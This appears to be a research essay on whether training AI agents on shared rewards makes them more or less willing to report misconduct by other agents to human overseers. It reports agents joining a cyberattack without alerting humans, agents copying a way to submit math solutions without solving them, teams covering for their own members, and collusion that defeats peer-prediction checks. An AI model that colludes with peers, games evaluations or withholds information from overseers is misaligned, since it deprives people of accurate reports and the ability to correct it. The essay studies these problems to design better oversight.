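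So the agents had not simply become reluctant to criticise each other. A review that catches a bug raises the team's score before anyone outside sees the work. In the terms of the formula, d is large and L is close to zero. A report to an outsider did not raise the score in this way during training. This difference would explain why peer review grew while reports to outsiders shrank, although the paper doesn't test this directly. Peer review also differs from peer-reporting in that it goes to teammates and usually concerns honest mistakes.

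### Cooperation that depends on enforcement

The researchers also tested the saved versions in several games in which agents could help their group or themselves. In a public-goods game without punishment, agents contributed 49% of their points at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about 51% at step 200. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When agents could punish one another, they contributed 94% to 97% throughout training.

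A second game, the stag hunt, tested trust. Each of eight agents could take a safe reward of 4 or join a hunt that gave a reward only if at least six took part. The share joining the hunt fell from 98% to 56%. As this happened, agents talked more about the risk that others would let them down, but not more about self-interest.

These results make it hard to say that a shared reward made the agents either selfish or devoted to the group. They cooperated reliably when others in the group could sanction them, and less reliably when they had to trust one another. These sanctions did not involve reporting to an overseer. Only one game, a shared fishery, had a reporting authority, and it provides little evidence about reporting. The agents never used the authority, but they had hardly anything to report because they asked for close to the sustainable amount of fish at every stage.

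In another scenario, which resembled the volunteer's dilemma, eight crew members were running out of air, and two had to leave so that the other six could survive. Enough agents left in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, two of the 30 crews failed. They drew lots, but most of the agents chosen declined to go, and no one else volunteered in time. Two failures are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a team can agree that someone must act and still leave it to others.

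### What caused the decline?

*Avalon-M1* suggests that agents became insular because training never rewarded them for reporting to outsiders. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes. To do that, the researchers would need to train a second model in the same way but also reward it for true reports.

The study also had no comparable model trained to work alone on the same tasks with the same computing power, so we can't tell whether the collective reward mattered. Any training that rewards finishing the job within a time limit might reduce reporting, whether the reward goes to one agent or is shared by nine. The earliest version tested had already completed 50 training steps, so the reporting rate before this training is also unknown.

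The researchers also added new kinds of task during the study as these became available, so later versions differ in more than the length of their training. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents that pressed the team to join in ran on the version from step 150 until the tests reached step 186, when the researchers had to switch them to whichever version they were testing. This switch can't explain the collapse in reporting, since reports had already fallen to between 0% and 3% by step 150, but it might explain why fewer agents even considered reporting at the end.

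Finally, all the teams shared one set of weights, so no rival groups competed to leave descendants. The experiment does show that a collective reward doesn't preserve reporting by itself. We don't yet know whether it would if reports raised the team's score, but the growth of peer review is a modest reason to think it might.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

The result was starker in the real incident behind the cyberattack scenario. Wijk and colleagues used AI classifiers to search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to alert humans or considered it. They found only three to six that considered it and none that did it. Some of these agents thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it, and some raised the matter with other agents instead, which counts as a warning rather than a report. The classifiers made mistakes, so the true number may differ somewhat,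 but it would have to be many times larger to change the conclusion that reporting was rare.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks for the sake of what they called the "collective", by running experiments to give other agents information. This is puzzling if training rewards each agent only for its own success.

One conjecture is that OpenAI had trained the agents on a shared reward. Suppose five agents each work on a problem, and each receives one point for every correct answer in the group. One agent has a 20% chance of solving its own problem. It could give up and try something risky that would raise each teammate's chance of success by 10 percentage points. This would lose it 0.2 points on average under an individual reward, but under the shared reward it would also gain 0.4 points from its teammates' answers, so training would reinforce the sacrifice. The habit could then persist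 in an evaluation that scores every agent separately, where it would lower the agent's expected score.

This has some support. OpenAI has said that it trains agents to work together on the same task, and that it believes this led to some unsanctioned collaboration during training. But training agents to work together doesn't necessarily mean giving them a shared reward. An agent that assists a leader and submits no answer of its own has no score to sacrifice, so learning that role wouldn't teach it to give one up. Companies also commonly train a model on whether its own answer is correct. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how training produced the behaviour, so their report can't settle the matter.

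A rival explanation is that agents have learned to obey a coordinating agent and may do so even when it means giving up their own tasks. Sacrifices should then depend on pressure from other agents, whereas under a shared reward they should depend on the agent's estimate of the benefit to the group. The incident contains examples of both. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that others recruited to end their own runs, sometimes by pressing hard. But other agents volunteered without being asked and called their actions altruistic, and one withdrew because it judged the benefit too small to justify the risk to its own task.

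The sacrifices may also have been smaller than they look. Recruiters often sought out agents with little budget left, and a few agents believed they had already lost their own score. An agent loses little by giving up a task it has almost no chance of completing, so even a slight inclination to help could be enough to make it do so. Capable agents may also learn to cooperate by working alongside others, without a shared reward.

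*Avalon-M1* offers mixed evidence on the conjecture. During training on a collective reward, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But the model was no more generous in the public-goods game at step 200 than at step 50. A shared reward may teach agents to help on joint work but not to make sacrifices in general.

The conjecture is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't strongly favour it over obedience. The choice between them matters less for peer-reporting than it might seem, because an agent trained on a shared reward has no reason to alert an outsider unless its group gains, and an agent that obeys its peers will alert one only if a peer tells it to.

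### Parochial altruism

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles define parochial altruism as a willingness to help members of one's own group at a cost to oneself, and hostility towards outsiders.

Altruism and hostility toward other groups are each hard to explain alone. Altruists lose out to free riders, and hostile individuals do worse than tolerant ones because they get into fights and miss the benefits of peaceful exchange. Choi and Bowles argue that each trait creates the conditions for the other. Hostility makes conflict between groups more common, and groups with many altruists who are willing to fight tend to win. The winners then spread at the losers' expense, which can make up for what altruists lose within their groups. In simulations of conditions that early humans probably faced, neither trait could survive by itself, but the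 two could evolve together. *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (2025) also describes cooperation within groups and war as "born at the same time".

The same logic limits how much selection between groups can promote honest reporting. Such selection favours acts that help one group beat another, whatever their effect on everyone else. It would favour an agent that gives up its own score to help its team win and doesn't tell the overseer how the team won. A reporter that protects the user at its team's expense would do badly, even though its act is at least as generous.

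Parochial agents might still report agents on other teams. If a developer ranks teams against one another, a report that gets a rival team fined helps the reporter's own team. Selection between teams could therefore produce agents that readily expose other teams and cover for their own. It could also encourage false accusations, as competition between individual agents did in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

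So far there is little sign that a collective reward makes agents hostile to outsiders. In one of the games in *Avalon-M1*, eight agents in two teams could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against the other team or put them in a pool that benefited everyone. Spending against the other team fell from 56% of tokens at step 50 to about 2% around steps 150 to 165, then rose to 10–12%. The common pool, the only option that helped the other team, never received more than 1%.

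This is roughly what one would expect from their training, which compared attempts at a task but usually didn't pit teams against rivals they could harm. Indifference, without any hostility, is enough to keep agents silent towards an overseer if reporting takes time and brings their team nothing. Training that made teams compete for the same customers or computing power might produce something closer to what Choi and Bowles describe.

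*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* also predicts that group selection will produce viciousness between groups, and argues that groups of AIs will outcompete groups that include humans unless the humans add something of value. An overseer can meet that condition just by deciding which teams the developer copies. However, if the overseer rarely audits but punishes every team that comes forward, teams that withhold information from it will do better than teams that don't.

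## How could training make honest reporting pay?

Developers can encourage reporting by rewarding reporters, reducing what agents lose by reporting, penalizing teams less when they report themselves, or grouping reporters together. Rewards can offset a reporter's losses, so that reporting spreads even when the developer copies agents by their individual scores. Lighter penalties and grouping usually leave a reporter worse off than its silent teammates, so these two methods still depend on selection between teams or on a collective reward.

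In the earlier example, the reporter loses 1 by reporting, and its team of ten gains a total benefit (B) of 5. Random teams have a relatedness (r) of about 0.1, so rB is about 0.5. This is less than the reporter's loss, so reporters become less common.

| Change | Effect in the example | Is reporting still costly? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay reporters | An average payment above 0.5 makes up the shortfall | No |
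| Lower the cost | Cutting c from 1 to 0.6 lowers the relatedness needed from 0.2 to 0.12 | Yes, until c falls below 0.5 |
| Treat self-reporting teams leniently | B rises if the overseer would otherwise have penalised the team | Yes, unless the reporter's own share of B exceeds c |
| Group reporters together | r rises, up to 1 in uniform teams | Yes |

These figures assume that the developer ranks all agents on one list. If it copies the best agent from each team instead, the reporter's teammates gain the same 0.5 from the report, so the payment has to exceed the full cost of 1.

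The reward for reporting also has to count in the score that decides which agents to copy. If it counts only in the gradient updates, those updates will train agents to report while copying keeps removing the ones that do. An agent that learned to report for a reward may also stop when the reward stops. In a model by Brennan and colleagues, learners abandoned a rule once only the task earned a reward.

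### How sure a reporter has to be

Paying for every accusation would encourage careless ones. An overseer could instead pay R for a report it upholds and fine the reporter W for one it rejects. If u is the chance that it upholds the report, reporting pays when

uR − (1 − u)W > c.

The whistleblower in Ercole's model of the National Health Service faces the same kind of gamble. Reporting always carries a personal cost, and it brings a benefit if managers accept the report or a punishment if they reject it. If the reward R and the penalty W are both 5 and the cost c is 1, the probability u that the report is accepted has to exceed 0.6 for the reporter to gain on average.

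That standard is hard to meet when misconduct is rare. Suppose 2% of cases are misconduct, and an agent detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of honest cases. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| | Misconduct | Honest work | Share of suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 20 | 980 | |
| Cases the agent suspects | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Cases it still suspects after an equally accurate, independent check | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |

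Even if the overseer always judges correctly, an agent that reported every suspicion would lose 3.3 points per report on average. An honest agent therefore does better to keep quiet unless it checks first. Reporting after a check is worthwhile as long as each check lowers its score by less than about 0.75 points. The check has to be independent, such as running a new test, because a model that rereads the same code may repeat its mistake.

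*AIs as Whistleblowers*, a proposal to give AI systems inside AI companies their own reporting channels, also recommends that agents check a concern before reporting it. In one example, an assistant notices that a safety test now skips three cases. It looks up the change and finds that two senior engineers approved it and that better tests replaced the old ones, so it files no report. The proposal leaves open how much effort an agent should devote to such checks, since they use the user's token budget and may delay the main task.

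Successful deterrence weakens the incentive to report. If misconduct falls from 2% of cases to 0.2%, only 3.5% of the agent's first suspicions are right, and only 39% of those that remain after the check, so the agent no longer gains by reporting. Dropping the fine would lower the required u to 0.2. But at the original rate of misconduct, agents would then report every suspicion, and 49 of 67 reports would be wrong. A developer could instead plant known cheats in some jobs, which would keep true reports worthwhile and reveal which agents miss misconduct or ignore it.

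Even an agent that is certain of what it saw will stay silent if the overseer upholds fewer than 60% of true reports.

### False and retaliatory reports

Some agents will accuse a rival they know to be innocent, as the bad agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations did. Suppose getting rid of the rival is worth V to the accuser. With the same payment, fine and cost, lying is profitable only if V exceeds 50 when the overseer upholds 10% of false reports, but that threshold falls to 10 when it upholds 30%. Better checking therefore protects innocent agents without a higher fine, which would also deter honest reporters who are unsure.

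In *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (2011), David Rand and Martin Nowak modelled a game in which players could decline to take part and could punish anyone, not only cheats. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and selection favoured a good deal of antisocial punishment, which targets those who cooperate. They concluded that punishment mostly serves to protect the punisher against competitors. Agents would have the same freedom to punish anyone if their overseer believed every accusation, but an overseer that checks reports can limit that freedom.

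Agents may also accuse a reporter to discredit it. Ercole notes that retaliatory referrals of British doctors and nurses to their professional regulators were common enough for one regulator to commission a review. In his model, colleagues build a documented case against a whistleblower only if the private benefit exceeds the expected extra harm they would suffer, compared with silent bystanders, if the truth came out. If retaliating is worth 2 to a colleague and the truth has a 20% chance of emerging, the extra penalty must be at least 10 to deter retaliation, ignoring delays.

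Retaliation leaves a record, which makes it easier to punish than silence, and AI agents' logs may make it easier still. But the penalty, like an audit, has to come before the developer copies the agents. An organised group is also harder to deter than individuals acting separately, because its members can make sure their campaign succeeds and can hide it. Ercole recommends that overseers investigate a suspected conspiracy at once, without waiting to settle the original report.

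### Deals between reporter and reported

Rewarding true reports can encourage agents to stage misconduct. One agent cheats, another reports it, and they share the reward. If the reporter receives 5 and loses 1 by reporting, the pair gains overall whenever the cheating agent's penalty is below 4.

A high penalty prevents staging but gives a real cheater more reason to bribe a witness. Suppose the penalty is 10 points and the cheater would also lose the 3 points it gained by cheating. It could offer the witness 6 points' worth of help, more than the 4 the witness would earn by reporting, and both would be better off. Raising the payment for a report to 14 would leave no room for such a bribe, but the pair would then gain 3 points by staging a cheat, so no single payment prevents both bribery and staging.

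Although each witness may leave the reporting to the others, it is harder for a cheat to bribe several witnesses than one. If each could collect the payment of 5 for reporting, the cheat would have to offer each at least 4, so it could afford to silence three witnesses but not four. Copies of one model that share a collective reward don't need a bribe to stay silent, because the reporter already bears its share of the cheat's penalty.

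### Peer prediction

Everything so far assumes an overseer that can tell whether a report is true. Peer prediction doesn't need one, because it rewards agents according to how their answers match. Two agents examine the same job separately, and each answers "cheating" or "clean".

Rewarding all matching answers equally would fail. With the error rates above, an agent that suspects cheating expects the other agent to suspect cheating only 28% of the time, so it would earn more by answering "clean". The overseer must therefore give a larger reward for agreement on the rarer answer. If the reward is 10 when both answer "cheating" and 1 when both answer "clean", an agent that suspects cheating expects 2.8 from answering "cheating" and 0.7 from answering "clean". An agent that suspects nothing expects 0.9 from "clean" and 0.5 from "cheating". Each agent does best by being honest, provided that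 the other is honest too.

Unfortunately, the agents can do far better by ignoring the evidence.

| What both agents do | Average payment to each per job |
|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 1.07 |
| Always answer "clean" | 1 |
| Always answer "cheating" | 10 |

If a developer copied the teams with the highest payments, selection between groups would spread the ones that accuse everybody.

One fix is to reward agents for agreeing more often about the same job than about different jobs. Agents that always accuse then earn nothing, because they agree just as often about different jobs. Honest agents agree 90% of the time about the same job and 87% of the time about different jobs, so they earn a small reward. But two copies of one model might, without communicating, both settle on accusing whenever a job's file is longer than average. If half of all jobs have such files, the copies agree 100% of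 the time about the same job and 50% of the time about different jobs, so they earn many times more than honest agents.

Peer prediction also needs at least two witnesses, because an agent that was the only one to see a teammate delete evidence would lose reward by reporting it truthfully. The method is therefore safer as a supplement to occasional audits than as a replacement for an overseer. It also suits agents from different developers better than copies of one model.

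### Leniency for those who come forward

In the earlier calculation, removing the 5-point deduction for a reported case made reporting worthwhile for the team when audits caught three cheats in ten, but not when they caught one in ten. Leniency therefore works only when audits catch enough of the cheating. It should also end once an audit begins, because otherwise a team could cheat and confess only if it was audited.

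Competition regulators use leniency against cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly fix prices. They grant immunity to the first member that cooperates, and Ercole explains that this makes members race to confess instead of staying silent. A similar rule for AI teams would discourage agents from waiting for someone else to report. But if the rule spared only the reporter and penalised the rest of its team, selection between teams would work against reporters, so a developer who copies whole teams needs to spare the whole team when one member reports.

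Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who support a report, so they need not fear being investigated themselves. If this fear adds 2 to how serious a case must be before colleagues will support it, and other deterrents add 2 more, an amnesty would lower the threshold from 4 to 2. The National Health Service has no such provision. More simply, investigators could establish whether a problem involves one person or a whole team before asking for testimony.

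An amnesty could encourage AI agents that have hardcoded answers to expose others that have done the same. The overseer should still cancel any points the reporting agents gained by cheating, or selection will favour agents that cheat and then inform on their rivals. Ercole also warns that removing one obstacle may achieve nothing while others remain. A report succeeds only if somebody files it, enough colleagues support it and any campaign against the reporter fails.

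### Reporting when it costs something

People will sometimes pay to expose misconduct. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, using a task in which misreporting dice rolls earned money at a charity's expense. Participants told either a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy, and they made more unethical requests of AI agents. Another 300 participants could then pay to flag an instruction, which cancelled the instructor's gain and benefited the charity.

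Observers flagged the more unethical instructions more often, whether the agent was human or AI. In the experiment, this cancelled out the extra harm from delegating to AI. The result supports the idea that costly reporting can reduce harm, but the observers were people, and their flags targeted the person giving instructions and took effect automatically. The experiment also did not test selection, because observers were not copied according to their earnings.

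### Hotlines for AI agents

Two hotlines where agents can report one another opened in September 2026 after a series of incidents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). They mainly reduce what an agent loses by reporting.

Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* describes two hotlines where AI agents can file reports. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developed the AI Contact Hotline for agents in isolated environments that can request web pages but can't send data in the usual way. Such an agent writes its report into the web address it requests. AI Agent Hotline is for agents with unrestricted internet access. They can file a report with standard programming commands, without a browser or email account, and can choose to make it public. People can also submit reports to both hotlines.

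The hotlines address one obstacle that Wijk and colleagues found in the Hugging Face incident, where some agents saw no easy way to report. They help agents that thought reporting wasn't their task less, and they don't restore any reward an agent loses by reporting. A channel out of an isolated environment is also a security risk, because an agent could use it to send out confidential data.

Most other channels are for people and companies. The European Union's whistleblower tool takes confidential or anonymous reports from people professionally connected to AI providers, such as employees and contractors (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). More than 120 organisations have proposed that participating companies disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). Such records could help an overseer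 check what agents report.

Agents may speak up more readily if they expect to lose their reward for breaking the rules. Diario Popular describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 hard mathematics problems after being told that they would. One agent found a way to submit a solution without solving the problem, and many copied it. Another publicly denounced the cheating. Opposition then spread as fast as the cheating had and drew in even more agents. The denunciation seems closer to a warning than a report, and the experiment doesn't show that the threat of losing the reward caused it.

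### Should AI agents report at all?

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI systems inside companies will often be well placed to notice misconduct, because they read code, files and messages as part of their work. As AI systems take over more research, employees may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice misconduct themselves. Human whistleblowers also risk their careers. Telling the user isn't always a good alternative, because the user may be responsible for the misconduct or may accidentally alert whoever is.

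But according to the proposal, agents have little need to report a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) while people can inspect and correct it directly. If so, peer-reporting would add little for now. The Hugging Face incident is a good reason to doubt this, since hundreds of agents joined the attack before anyone corrected them. A quick report might have helped even though people could inspect the agents.

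A more convincing objection is that dedicated AI monitors may catch the same misconduct without distracting other agents from their work. Reporting would still help if someone compromised the monitor, but it is uncertain how much. Reporters may also need private workspaces so that a suspect doesn't discover the investigation, and an agent with bad intentions could misuse them. Under the proposal, monitors could therefore see these workspaces but users could not.

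Fear of being reported could also make users distrust their agents. Dubach, in *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out*, recalls the outcry when Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 might contact the press or regulators about a user's wrongdoing. He thinks much of the anger came from people who misunderstood how unusual the conditions had to be. However, he cites the programmer Simon Willison's finding that nearly all the models Willison tested would report fraud if given evidence and an email tool.

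Privacy campaigners object to the access that agents need. Fight for the Future's *AI SNITCHES*, a petition to six technology companies, rejects AI agents in people's digital lives partly because of surveillance. *AIs as Whistleblowers* counters that reporting adds little to the monitoring AI companies already plan, since agents would use only the access they already have. That argument is reasonable for an agent that comes across misconduct during its work, but it is less reassuring if training rewards reports, because an agent would then have a reason to search every private file it can open.

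Limiting reports to other agents' conduct would protect users better, but not completely. If a user tells an agent to cheat, a teammate that reports the agent will usually expose the user too. Companies may also be reluctant to deploy agents that can report the companies' own misconduct. *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that governments may have to require companies to do so, as some already require whistleblowing policies for human staff.
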